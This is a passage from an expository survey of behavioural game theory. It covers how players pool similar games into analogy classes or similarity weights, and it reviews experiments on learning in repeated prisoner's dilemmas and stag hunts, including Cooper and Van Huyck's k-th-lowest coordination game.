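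Mengel uses the model to explain a puzzling result from an experiment by Goeree and Holt. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two people each claim between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the higher claimant also pays a penalty R to the lower one. For any R above 1, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. In the experiment, about 80 per cent of people claimed 180 when R was 180, but about 80 per cent claimed 300 when R was 5.

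Mengel suggests that people outside the laboratory mostly meet versions of the game with no penalty, where claiming 300 is safe, and that they put the rare version with R = 5 in the same category. Against someone who claims 300, the best reply at R = 5 is 299, which earns 304 instead of 300. In a rare game, a gain of 4 points is too small to justify the effort of treating it separately. The explanation is coherent, but it depends on how often people meet such games in daily life, which nobody has measured.

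Mengel also examined a pair of equally frequent games that Jehiel used in 2005. Player 1 chooses high or low, and player 2 chooses among four actions. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| Player 1's choice | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, high** | 5, 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Game 1, low** | 4, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Game 2, high** | 3, 0 | 4, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Game 2, low** | 0, 2 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

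Suppose player 1 pools the games and player 2 doesn't. In one analogy-based expectation equilibrium, player 2 chooses a in game 1 and b in game 2, so player 1 expects each half the time in both games. She expects to earn 3.5 from low and 2.5 from high in game 1, and the reverse in game 2, so she chooses low in game 1 and high in game 2. Because player 2 responds to her pooling, she earns 4 in each game, twice her payoff in its only Nash equilibrium (high and c in game 1, low and d in game 2).

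Mengel points out that this can't last if player 1 learns which partition to use. While player 2 keeps choosing a and b, player 1 can earn 5 in each game by separating them, so she will start to do so. Player 2 then has a reason to change. Player 1 would keep the coarse partition only if she anticipated these consequences.

### Classes that minimise prediction error

People may also sort games by how their opponents behave in them. Jehiel and Weber (2025), in *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, assume that a player can keep only a fixed number of classes, perhaps because of limited memory. She groups the games so that the average behaviour in each class is as close as possible to the behaviour in its games, which statisticians call *clustering*. In the example with U and D, a player with two classes would separate the games at once. The pooling mistake remains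 only when there are more kinds of behaviour than classes.

The way players group situations changes the data they are grouping, whereas in ordinary clustering the data are fixed. Players' categories affect their expectations, which affect their choices, and those choices are the data they categorize. A partition can therefore lead to choices that reinforce it or to choices that cause players to abandon it.

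Jehiel and Weber show self-reinforcement in a game where two players see a value θ, and each wants to choose a number close to both θ and the other's number. If r is the weight on matching the other player, the best choice is (1 − r) × θ + r × (the other's expected number). Players with correct expectations choose θ. If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and both players put values below 0.3 in one class and the rest in another, the average choices in the two classes are 0.15 and 0.65.

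At θ = 0.35 and r = 0.8, a player expects 0.65 and so chooses 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.59. This is much closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, so players keep 0.35 in the upper class. If r were 0, they would choose 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, and would move the border. By the same calculation, players keep a border at 0.3 whenever r is above about 0.29. As r approaches 1, almost any division of the values is self-sustaining, so two societies facing identical conditions could settle into different categories and behaviour.

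The opposite happens in their example of an employer with three types of worker. Type a always shirks, type b always works hard, and type c works hard only if the chance of being monitored is high enough. The employer sorts the workers into two classes. If she groups c with a, she expects shirking and monitors, so c works hard and begins to look like b. If she groups c with b, she doesn't monitor, so c shirks and begins to look like a.

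No single partition can last in a population of such employers. In the steady state, some employers group c with a and others group c with b, in proportions that leave c indifferent between working and shirking. Suppose a, b and c make up 40, 40 and 20 per cent of workers, an employer monitors anyone she thinks at least 60 per cent likely to shirk, and c shirks half the time. Employers who group c with a put c's chance of shirking at 5/6, while those who group c with b put it at 1/6, even though both have seen the same records. Jehiel and Weber suggest that this could help explain why conflicting beliefs about a minority group's work habits coexist in one society.

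They find the same contrast in a family of games that includes standard models of competing firms. Partitions tend to reinforce themselves when players want to do more of something as others do more of it, for example when firms match each other's price rises. Partitions that divide the games into intervals undo themselves when players want to do less as others do more, for example when firms choose how much to produce.

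### When pooling is sensible

Pooling can also improve predictions. A player who has seen only a few rounds of a game has an unreliable estimate of how people play it. Adding rounds from a similar game makes the estimate steadier but pulls it away from the true value. Statisticians call this the *bias-variance trade-off*.

Suppose a player has 4 observations of the present game, in which opponents cooperate with probability 0.5, and 20 observations of a similar game, in which they cooperate with probability 0.5 + d. If she uses only the first 4, her expected squared error is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. If she pools all 24, her estimate has a bias of (20/24) × d and, with sampling noise included, an expected squared error of about 0.0104 + 0.66 × d². Pooling is better if d is less than about 0.28. At d = 0.1, the pooled error is 0.017, just over a quarter of the unpooled error. At d = 0.4, it is 0.116,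 nearly twice the unpooled error.

With 20 observations of each game, pooling helps only if d is below about 0.16. So a sensible player should divide her classes more finely as direct evidence accumulates. *Optimal categorization* (Mohlin, 2014) derives the general result that, for a single person making predictions, the best categories are larger where outcomes are noisier and smaller where data are plentiful. *Categorization and Coordination* (Daskalova and Vriend, 2020) likewise finds that fewer categories can predict better even when extra ones carry no penalty.

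Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), in *Categorization in Games*, apply this to games. A player wants each class to contain a minimum amount of data. A situation with enough data gets its own class. She groups rarer situations with those that seem most similar, but never combines situations she considers too different, even if a class then falls short of the minimum. Her sense of similarity comes from outside the model, from psychology or culture.

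Their main example is the *chainstore game*. A chain store meets a series of potential competitors, one per round. Suppose the store earns 5 when a competitor stays out, 2 when it accepts an entrant and 0 when it fights one. Competitors want to enter only if the store will accept them. In the last round, the store has nothing to gain from fighting, so it accepts. Fighting in the second-to-last round therefore deters nobody, so the store accepts then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Standard theory thus predicts that every competitor will enter, which many people find implausible.

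Jehiel and Mohlin find an equilibrium in which competitors stay out until near the end. With these payoffs and 20 rounds, only the last competitor enters. Any earlier entry is a mistake, so the store has little data on what happens after it fights. It therefore pools all the situations that follow an unbroken record of toughness, in which competitors stay out 90 per cent of the time. If someone enters in round 19, the store expects to earn 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 from fighting now and keeping its reputation for the last round, against 4 from accepting both entrants. So it fights, although the last competitor will enter whatever the store does.

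This result depends on which situations players are assumed to treat as similar. They must regard a store that has ever given in as entirely unlike one that never has. If competitors also group together situations from different rounds, Jehiel and Mohlin find another equilibrium, in which competitors enter only by mistake. If players need very little data to form a category, the standard prediction returns.

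The two ways of deriving classes also lead to different predictions about well-documented games. Jehiel and Weber's players have a limited number of classes, so they can keep making mistakes about games they have seen thousands of times, whereas Jehiel and Mohlin's players are limited by data and make mistakes only about rare situations. An experiment that gave people ample records of many different games and checked whether the mistakes persist would help decide between them.

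### How the predictions differ from those of similarity weights

In a model with classes, a past round counts fully if it is in the same class as the current one and not at all otherwise, whereas a similarity function can give it any weight in between. In the example with U and D, suppose that the two games are equally frequent and that each round of the other game counts as a quarter of a round. The player then expects A with probability 0.8 in game 1 and 0.2 in game 2, and she chooses correctly in both. She makes the mistake only if the weight is above a half.

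Giving observations of the similar game partial weight can also predict better than pooling them fully. In the case with 4 and 20 observations, if d is 0.2, pooling gives an expected squared error of 0.037, while counting each observation of the similar game as a quarter of one lowers it to 0.028. But the best weight depends on d, which the player doesn't know. Rough classes are easier to use, and *Prior Symmetry, Similarity-Based Reasoning* shows that a suitable method of categorising predicts as well as Bayesian reasoning in environments that treat objects and features symmetrically.

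The two approaches also differ on whether early play can permanently determine the outcome. In Steiner and Stewart's investment game, smooth similarity weights lead all players to the same investment threshold, θ = 0.5. If both players instead put all values of θ between 0.4 and 0.8 in one class, either expectation about investment can confirm itself. When they expect investment throughout the class, investing is profitable at every value in it, so both invest. When they expect no investment, neither invests. Early play determines which expectation takes hold, and behaviour can jump at the boundary between classes.

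The outcome is different when a class includes games in which one action is dominant. If the class runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and all values are equally common, investing is dominant in half of its games, so players expect investment at least half the time. That is enough to make investing worthwhile at every value in the class.

The approaches are formally closer than these cases suggest. Jehiel notes that one can rewrite Steiner and Stewart's model in terms of analogy classes by treating a player at each value of θ as a separate person with her own neighbourhood of similar games. The difference is whether neighbourhoods overlap or have fixed borders. They overlap when a player draws on the games closest to her current one, and have fixed borders when someone else has already sorted the data. Behaviour should therefore jump at the borders when players rely on records that report averages for fixed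 groups of games, and change more gradually when they search their own memory for nearby cases.

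## Experiments on learning from one repeated match to the next

When someone starts a new repeated prisoner's dilemma with a stranger, their earlier matches are highly relevant in both kinds of model. A similarity function would give them close to full weight, and a player who sorts situations into classes would put all the matches in the same class.

### How the experiments work

In a typical session, 12 to 20 people play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemma matches. Each match has a random length and pairs people with new anonymous partners. The payoffs and the chance of another round stay fixed throughout the session.

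Researchers mostly look at the first round of each match, when a player knows nothing about her current partner. In later rounds she reacts to what that partner has done. If she opens match 30 differently from match 1, the change must come from what she saw or worked out in between. First rounds are also easier to compare because matches differ in length.

When fewer than 20 people play dozens of matches, some pairs meet again without knowing it. This seems to matter little. In the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled for their survey, first-round cooperation differed by less than 2 percentage points between sessions that ruled out repeat meetings and those that didn't, which could easily be due to chance.

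### How cooperation changes over a session

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used this design with 266 students at New York University. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 points and the cooperator earned 12. If both defected, each earned 25. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment. The chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4, which made six treatments in all. People played between 23 and 77 matches.

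The table below shows the share of people who cooperated in the first round. The third column shows how many partners must be conditional cooperators, rather than permanent defectors, for cooperating to be the better plan.

| Chance of another round | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cooperators needed | Opening cooperation, first match | Opening cooperation, all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | never worthwhile | 34% | 10% |
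| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first match, people hardly responded to the chance of another round, and at a payoff of 40 they cooperated less when matches were longer. Over the whole session, they cooperated more when matches were longer, at every payoff.

In five of the six treatments, cooperation changed as one would expect if people learned how many cooperators were in the room and chose the better plan. It fell where the first match had fewer cooperators than needed, and rose in the two treatments at the bottom of the table, which had more than enough. The exception is the third row, where 57 per cent opened with cooperation, well above the 38 per cent needed, yet cooperation fell. It averaged 39 per cent, almost exactly the share at which the two plans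 earn the same, though that may be a coincidence.

Sessions with identical rules also diverged over time. In the three treatments where cooperation was risk-dominant (those where fewer than half of partners had to cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile), opening cooperation rose from 47 per cent in matches that began in the first 10 rounds of the session to 71 per cent in those that began in rounds 111 to 120. But three of the nine sessions in these treatments ended with less cooperation than they started with.

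Subjects' lack of experience also explains why early experiments found only a small effect from a higher chance of another round. When Roth and Murnighan (1978) raised that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9, cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. Their subjects played a single match in each treatment, against a programmed opponent. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette used newer data from 15 papers and 2,415 people to estimate the effect of the same change at Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. The estimated increase is 14 percentage points in the first match, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

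### The effect of the previous partner

If players learn about strangers from other strangers, a cooperative partner in one match should make them more cooperative in the next. Dal Bó and Fréchette found this in all six treatments of their 2011 experiment. Players whose last partner had opened with cooperation were more likely to do so themselves, by 34 percentage points in the treatment where mutual cooperation paid 40 and the chance of another round was 3/4, and by 7 to 15 points in the other five. The average effect across the experiments in the survey was 12 points.

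One partner's choice can change the decision of a player who is close to indifferent, which may help explain why a single observation has such large effects. In the treatment with the 34-point effect, cooperation is worthwhile once 27 per cent of partners cooperate. A player who has met 5 cooperators among 20 partners estimates 25 per cent and should defect. If the next partner cooperates, her estimate becomes 6 in 21, or 29 per cent, and she should cooperate.

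Some of the 12 points may have another source, because a player whose last partner cooperated is more likely to be in a cooperative session, where many earlier partners also cooperated. The survey's estimate allows for lasting differences between individuals, which should remove part of this effect, but cooperation also drifts over time within a session.

Players also reacted to the length of the previous match, which carried no information because the chance of another round was fixed and everyone knew it. They were about 6 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation after a match of 15 rounds than after a match of 5. Misunderstanding can't explain much of this, because when Dal Bó (2005) asked people how long they expected a match to last, the average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, against true averages of 2 and 4. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022) found that unusually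 long matches early in a session were followed by more cooperation much later.

### A model in which only the opening move changes

*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) explains these patterns with a form of reinforcement learning that affects only the first round of each match. In later rounds, the simulated players respond to the previous round in the same way in every game and at every stage of a session. Real players come close to this. Across 161 sessions, people cooperated 97 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 5 per cent after mutual defection and about a third of the time after a round in which one cooperated and the other defected.

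The model rescales payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, l the loss from cooperating with a defector and δ the chance of another round. The index

Δ = δ − (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

measures how far δ lies above the level at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant. A player opens a match with cooperation with probability

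p = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βΔ + e))),

where e is her experience, which starts at zero. After each match she multiplies her total payoff from it by a learning rate λ. She adds the result to e if she had opened with cooperation and subtracts it if she had opened with defection. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder estimate α at −0.268, β at 1.291 and λ at 0.182.

Take a game with g = l = 2 and δ = 0.8, so that Δ = 0. A new player opens with cooperation 43 per cent of the time. What happens next depends on her first match, which here lasts five rounds:

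- If both players cooperate throughout, she earns 5 and her probability rises to 66 per cent.
- If she defects against a cooperator and both then defect, she earns 3 and it falls to 31 per cent.
- If she cooperates with a defector and both then defect, she loses 2 and it falls to 35 per cent.

If both players defect throughout, she earns 0 and learns nothing. The payoff from mutual defection therefore works like the aspiration level in case-based decision theory, though *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* puts people's aspirations higher, between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

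The model accounts for the effect of match length because a long cooperative match earns a larger total payoff and so reinforces cooperation more. The model fitted worse when Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder replaced the total with the average payoff per round.

To test the model on new sessions, they split the 161 sessions into ten groups, estimated the model on nine and simulated the tenth, using only its payoffs, continuation probability, and number and length of matches. In a harder test, they left out all the sessions in one range of Δ and predicted them from the rest. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors, in percentage points, for a session's average cooperation.

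| Method | New sessions | New range of games |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every session | 23 | 30 |
| Straight line in Δ | 14 | 16 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12 | 15 |
| Learning model | 12 | 13 |

The learning model clearly beats the straight line. Its lead over the best machine-learning method is not statistically significant in either test, but the model has only six parameters, and one can see why it makes each prediction. Letting players learn in later rounds too, or dividing them into two types, barely changed the error.

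Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder calculate that, by the last match, learning produces about 88 per cent of the differences between treatments in the model's opening moves, rather than the direct influence of the payoffs and δ. Outcomes in the simulations can also depend heavily on luck. For games with intermediate values of Δ, the range covering 90 per cent of simulated sessions still runs from no cooperation to 79 per cent after 10,000 matches. Two players with the same learning rule can end up behaving in opposite ways because they met different partners, so an experimenter who sees a committed defector and a committed cooperator may wrongly conclude that they started with different characters.

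The model predicts group averages, which is weaker evidence about how individual players think. An alternative model, in which players learn beliefs about how many others use tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), had a typical error of about 14 points. Unlike the first model, it also has players follow fixed strategies apart from occasional mistakes, so the difference in error does not show that reinforcement predicts behavior better than belief learning.

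### Patterns within a match

Players can also learn from similar moments within one match. In ordinary fictitious play, a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, regardless of order. Suppose an opponent who chooses between heads and tails has played each half the time, but has switched after 16 of the last 20 rounds. A player who only counts actions expects heads with probability 50 per cent. A player using a similarity rule counts a past round only if the round before it looked like the one just played. If she looks only at rounds that followed the same move by the opponent, she expects a switch with probability 80 per cent.

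Leonidas Spiliopoulos tested whether players detect patterns in their opponents' choices, using data from Nyarko and Schotter (2002). In that experiment, people repeatedly played a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and stated what they expected their opponent to do. In equilibrium both players choose unpredictably, so there should be no patterns to detect. In an early analysis, *Do repeated game players detect patterns in opponents?*, Spiliopoulos (2008) classed ten players as detecting two-round patterns and eleven as only counting the opponent's past choices. In *Pattern recognition and subjective belief learning in repeated mixed strategy games*, Spiliopoulos (2009) estimated the probability that a player detects patterns at 34 per cent from stated beliefs and choices together, and at 55 per cent from choices alone.

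The difference between the two figures suggests that some people respond to patterns they can't report. Spiliopoulos (2012), in *Pattern recognition and subjective belief learning in a repeated constant-sum game*, concludes that much of the skill is automatic, and that stated beliefs may therefore not reflect everything players learn. Players were also more likely to use patterns when their opponent's choices contained more exploitable ones.

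*Beyond fictitious play beliefs* (Spiliopoulos, 2013) added a second experiment and let the models match sequences of two to five rounds. Two-round patterns described people's beliefs best. However, the estimated parameters differed so much between the two experiments that typical values from unrelated studies predicted beliefs better. The evidence that some people look for patterns is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how they weight the past.

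None of these games was a prisoner's dilemma, where patterns matter for a different reason. A partner who plays tit for tat copies the player's last move. A player who only counts how often this partner cooperates might see cooperation half the time and miss that she could get steady cooperation by cooperating herself.

### Changing the game during a session

If players carry over expectations about other people, experience in one repeated prisoner's dilemma should affect play in another with different payoffs. In *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Chang 2024), people played ten matches of each of two games from the 2011 experiment, with a 3/4 chance of another round after each round. Mutual cooperation paid 48 in the easy game and 32 in the hard one. People who began with the easy game cooperated more in the hard game than people who began with the hard one, and the effect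 persisted. Starting with the hard game did not reduce cooperation in the easy game.

Chang attributes this to players carrying over experience from games where they are fairly sure what others will do to games where they are not. In the hard game, cooperating is worthwhile only if at least 81 per cent of partners cooperate, so newcomers have good reason to doubt that enough will. A group that arrives expecting cooperation can sustain it if enough members cooperate. But Chang ran only two sessions of eight people for each order of the games, and behaviour can diverge widely between sessions with identical rules, so the result needs a larger test.

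Cooperation carried over from earlier matches does not last when the new rules can't support it. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that when Fréchette and Yuksel (2014) changed the payoffs partway through a session so that steady mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, cooperation dropped quickly. Duffy and Ochs (2009) switched people from keeping one partner throughout a match to meeting a new one each round, and cooperation soon collapsed.

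### Learning about people, the game or the strategy

Dal Bó and Fréchette acknowledge that players in their experiment may be learning how a repeated game works, what the other participants are like, or how much risk they themselves are willing to take. Players may also simply be repeating whatever has earned them money. These explanations usually predict the same behavior. When two cooperators meet, both earn well and both see evidence that others cooperate, so a reinforcement learner and a belief learner should each start the next match by cooperating.

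Belief learning and reinforcement learning make different predictions about a player who defects against a cooperator. Belief learning should make her more willing to cooperate, because she has learned that at least one more person in the room does. But defecting has just earned her a high payoff, and in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's example this lowers her chance of cooperating from 43 to 31 per cent. The estimated effects of 7 to 34 points don't show which prediction is right, because they combine players who had cooperated with players who had defected. Estimating the effect separately for each group would be a direct test.

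Experiments can also ask players what they believe. In *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2020) had 394 people play 25 matches with the payoffs of the 2011 experiment and a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round. Before each match, players picked one of ten complete strategies, which the computer then played for them. In the first and last matches, they also earned money for accurately guessing how many others had picked each strategy. Everyone had first practised against themselves and tried out pairs of strategies, so they had some understanding of the game before they played anyone else.

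Players' beliefs changed with experience and became more accurate, which is good evidence that people learn about others. Beliefs in the first match also predicted cooperation throughout the session, so 25 matches did not erase the differences players started with. Players who scored high on a survey measure of trust reacted more strongly to cooperative partners, while those who scored low reacted more strongly to uncooperative ones.

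When people play against robots, their mistakes can't come from misjudging other people. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of *Facing the Grim Truth*, some players made the strategic error of cooperating with a robot after defecting themselves.

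## Experiments with a long series of similar games

Payoffs in those experiments mostly stayed the same throughout a session. Other experiments change the game in every round, usually within a small group whose members meet repeatedly.

### Seventy-five stag hunts

In *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) had six groups of eight people play 75 stag hunts each, with random pairings within each group. With payoffs rescaled, these are the stag hunts that illustrated case-based choice, in which hare always pays x and stag pays 1 if both players choose it. x changed every round and could take any value between 0 and 1.

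The payoffs on the screen hid this simple structure. According to Cooper and Van Huyck, who later reused the same games, two stag hunters each earned 370 points plus a constant, a hare hunter earned between 1 and 369 points plus the constant, and a lone stag hunter earned only the constant. The constant, a random number from 1 to 50, did not affect anyone's best reply, but it changed the highest number in the table from game to game. The computer also randomly chose whether stag was the first or second action, so a player who always picked the first would have hunted stag about half the time. Players could rely only on features common to all the games: hare is safe, joint stag hunting pays most, and hare is risk-dominant when x is above 0.5.

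In the early rounds, players hunted stag more often when x was below 0.5 than when it was above. LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd report that this difference disappeared over time, and that by the last rounds almost everyone hunted stag whatever the value of x.

This surprised researchers because, as Cooper and Van Huyck recall, the standard view was that groups who repeat one fixed stag hunt settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In this series, that would have meant hunting hare in about half of the games. Players instead hunted stag even when hare paid nearly as much as a successful stag hunt. At x = 0.95, stag is the better choice only for a player who is at least 95 per cent sure that her partner will also hunt stag.

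The contagion theorem also puts the border between stag and hare at x = 0.5, but it needs some games with an obvious answer, and this series had none. Pooling predicts instead that any border sustains itself if all values of x are equally common. Suppose everyone hunts stag when x is below some border b, and each player tracks only how often partners hunt stag across all games. That frequency settles at b, so stag is the better choice exactly when x is below b. A group that starts out trusting can therefore stay that way, although pooling alone doesn't explain why groups went on to hunt stag at every x.

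### Groups that settled elsewhere

Not every group ends up hunting stag. Van Huyck and Stahl (2018), in *Conditional behavior and learning in similar stag hunt games*, used *mean matching*, in which each player faces everyone else in the group at once and earns the average payoff. LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd cite this experiment as evidence that participants occasionally seem to learn the opposite convention of playing hare in every game.

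Other groups of subjects keep responding to the payoffs. In *When less information is good enough* (2018), Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown call the level of coordination in the original series "anomalously high" and report a variant with mean matching, 100 rounds and fixed action labels. Two stag hunters each earned 500, a lone stag hunter earned 100, and hare paid an amount Q that ranged from 0 to 600. When Q was below 100, stag was better whatever the others did, and when Q was above 500, hare was better. Some groups saw Q exactly, while others saw only private estimates of it.

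In this variant, a group should switch from stag to hare at Q = 300 if it follows risk dominance and at Q = 500 if it follows payoff dominance. Play moved towards 500 with both kinds of information. In the last 50 rounds, all eight players in one group hunted stag whenever Q was below 500 and hare whenever it was above. Another group switched at 400. Among players who saw Q exactly, individual switching points ranged from 344 to 504, excluding two players whose choices looked random.

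These results count against contagion, because this design did include games with an obvious answer at both ends. An asymmetric similarity function could reconcile the theorem with these results, but it would have to be very asymmetric. For a group to settle at 450, a common switching point, players would have to draw seven eighths of their evidence from games with a lower Q. A hundred rounds may also be too few for contagion to finish, though play was moving away from the predicted border.

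The players' explanations suggest that early play mattered a great deal. After the experiment, 19 per cent of them reported hunting stag whenever Q was below 500. Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown conclude from the comments of the group that coordinated perfectly that its members began with wishful thinking and had no equilibrium concept in mind. In two groups with low switching points, many members had started with low ones, and the others lowered theirs when they saw that they couldn't coordinate on anything higher. Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown also warn that the result may be due more to peculiarities of the full-information design than to any general appeal of payoff dominance.

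### A five-dollar wager

In the academic year 1997–98, John Van Huyck gave a talk at the University of Pittsburgh about the series of 75 stag hunts. David Cooper, then an assistant professor there, asked what would happen if a group that had learned to hunt stag went on to play a *minimum game*, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest choice in the group. Van Huyck bet Cooper $5 that the group would keep choosing the best equilibrium. Cooper thought that play would collapse to the safe one, as it usually does in large groups.

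They settled the bet with one session at Texas A&M University. Two groups of eight learned to choose stag, but in the minimum game both quickly moved to the safe equilibrium, so Cooper won. But both men agreed that the test was too harsh, because one doubtful player can lead all eight to the safe equilibrium.

They designed a more forgiving test and ran a few sessions but left the project unfinished. After Van Huyck died, Cooper completed it at Florida State University as a tribute, with 352 participants.

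### Matching the k-th lowest choice

In the new game, eight players each choose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each tries to match the k-th lowest number chosen by the other seven. If that number is m and the player chooses c, she earns

120 + 20m − 10(c − m)².

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 260 points, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns 140. For every k, all eight players choosing the same number is an equilibrium, and everyone choosing 7 is always the payoff-dominant one. A few low choices matter more when k is small. At k = 1, a single low choice among the other seven players lowers m, which makes the game almost a minimum game, while at k = 6 it takes six low choices. If the others choose completely at random, a player's best choice equals k.

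Cooper and Van Huyck compared three treatments. Players stayed in the same group of eight throughout and saw a summary of all eight choices after each round.

| First part | Second part | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 rounds, k changes every round | 14 |
| None | 42 rounds, k stays fixed | 18 |
| 75 stag hunts | 14 rounds, k changes every round | 12 |

Where k changed, each value from 1 to 7 came up once in every block of seven rounds. Three groups played with each fixed value of k from 1 to 6.

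Cooper and Van Huyck adapted a standard reinforcement model to predict how a changing k would affect play, adding a *dissimilarity weight* σ between 0 and 1. Each number from 1 to 7 starts with an initial weight. The player adds the payoffs she has earned from that number, counting rounds with the present k in full and multiplying payoffs from other rounds by 1 − σ. She chooses each number with probability proportional to its total. She learns only from rounds with the same k if σ = 1, and treats every round as the same game if σ = 0.

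For example, suppose a player has chosen 2 once at k = 2 and 6 once at k = 6, matching m both times and earning 160 and 240, and now k is 2 again. If we ignore the initial weights, she chooses 2 for certain when σ = 1. She chooses 6 with probability 43 per cent when σ = 0.5 and 60 per cent when σ = 0. If m is 2 again, choosing 6 earns her nothing.

Experience with high values of k thus raises choices when k is low, and experience with low values lowers them when k is high. The model therefore predicts that choices will respond less to k when k keeps changing than when each group plays with a single value of k.

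### What the stag hunts taught

Cooper and Van Huyck counted a group as having reached a convention if at least 80 per cent of its choices in the last 15 stag hunts fitted that convention. By this measure, 8 of the 12 groups reached the payoff-dominant convention, and 4 of those always hunted stag. A ninth group fell just short, at 79 per cent. No group settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium or on hare.

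Most of the change happened early. In the first round, 51 per cent of players chose stag. The average was 85 per cent over the first 15 rounds and 88 per cent over the last 15. All eight groups that reached the convention chose stag more often at the end than at the beginning, while three of the other four chose it less often.

These players then chose higher numbers in the k-th-lowest game than newcomers did. The gap was widest at low values of k and close to zero at k = 7. A lesson about payoff dominance should show up at low k, because newcomers already choose high numbers when k is high. A habit would produce the opposite pattern, since no action in a stag hunt corresponds to a number from 1 to 7.

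Cooper and Van Huyck tested two other explanations. First, players arriving from the stag hunts had already earned money and might have felt freer to take risks, so every participant in all three treatments received a random bonus of up to $5 before the k-th-lowest game. The amount of money people had did not matter much. Second, players might differ in character, with trusting people choosing stag first and high numbers later. The share of stag in the group over the whole series predicted later numbers, but a player's own choice in the first stag hunt and the first choices of the rest of the group did not.

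The evidence for a link between a group's stag hunting and its later choices comes from only 12 groups, and a more cautious statistical method raises the p-value to 0.06. The comparison between players with and without stag hunt experience uses more groups.

What the players learned is also uncertain. They may have learned to look for the payoff-dominant equilibrium, to aim for the best joint outcome whether or not it is an equilibrium, or to trust these seven people. The groups stayed together, so everyone knew that the others had played the same series. Cooper and Van Huyck acknowledge that the effect might disappear if players moved to a new group in between.

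### What a changing k taught

The second comparison matched the learning model's prediction. Average choices rose with k in every treatment, but more slowly when k kept changing than when it stayed fixed.

The gap between these two treatments grew with experience. In the first block of seven rounds, the average choice was 4.22 with a changing k and 4.27 with a fixed k. By the last block, the averages were 4.12 and 5.16, and groups with k fixed at 4, 5 or 6 had converged on 7. No group had k fixed at 7, where choices are usually highest, so the comparison probably understates the gap.

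Groups with a changing k also coordinated less well. In the last block, their choices differed from m by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.05 in the groups with a fixed k. Players with a changing k learned to tell the games apart to some degree. Over the 42 rounds, their choices fell at low values of k and rose at high ones, but their response to k remained flatter than in the groups with a fixed k.

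Cooper and Van Huyck looked for the cause in how players reacted to the previous round. The previous k had a highly significant effect on players' present choice, about a sixth as large as that of the present k. It would have had no effect if players had ignored other games or corrected for the differences between them.

They then examined whether players reacted less to the previous m when it came from a very different k. A player who weights experience by similarity should hardly react at k = 2 to what happened at k = 7. In the statistical model, however, players reacted almost as strongly to a distant game as to a near one. The coefficient on the previous m was 0.115, and it fell by 0.002 (standard error 0.003) with each step of distance between the two values of k.

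That estimate doesn't rule out an effect of similarity. An effect of −0.008 per step is within the usual margin of error, and would cut the reaction by about 40 per cent at a distance of six steps. The test also covers only the first 14 rounds, and only the influence of the round just before. Each k came up once per block, so the same k could occur twice in a row only where two blocks met. The test therefore compares near games with distant ones, and can't show whether players gave special weight to earlier rounds with exactly the same k, which they could look up in a history table on the screen.

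Cooper and Van Huyck see the result as support for the broad analogy classes in Jehiel's theory. Suppose every player pools the seven games and knows only how often people choose each number overall. If everyone chooses k in each game, each number comes up equally often in the pooled data. Under Cooper and Van Huyck's payoffs, a player who expects the other seven to choose independently, with each number equally likely, should also choose k. Everyone choosing k is therefore an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, and its average choice is 4, close to the 4.12 in the data.

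The match could be a coincidence, since 4 is the middle of the scale and the average was near it from the start. Everyone choosing 7 in every game is also an equilibrium with the same pooling, so the theory doesn't explain why groups didn't reach it. But the example shows that a player can respond strongly to the current k while learning equally from all past rounds. She uses the pooled data to predict people's choices, then works out what the k-th lowest is likely to be.

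Transfer therefore helped players who moved from stag hunts to the new game and hurt players who faced a constantly changing k. Cooper and Van Huyck suggest that an obvious break between two kinds of game prompts people to think about general principles, and that without such a break they may use a more mechanical rule.

### Prisoner's dilemmas with changing payoffs

*Dilemma games* (Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues, 2001) reports a different response to changing games. In the data that LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd took from this experiment, eight people in each of four sessions played six different prisoner's dilemmas over 24 rounds. Cooperation rose and fell sharply from one round to the next as the payoffs changed, because a sizeable number of players adjusted immediately to the current game.

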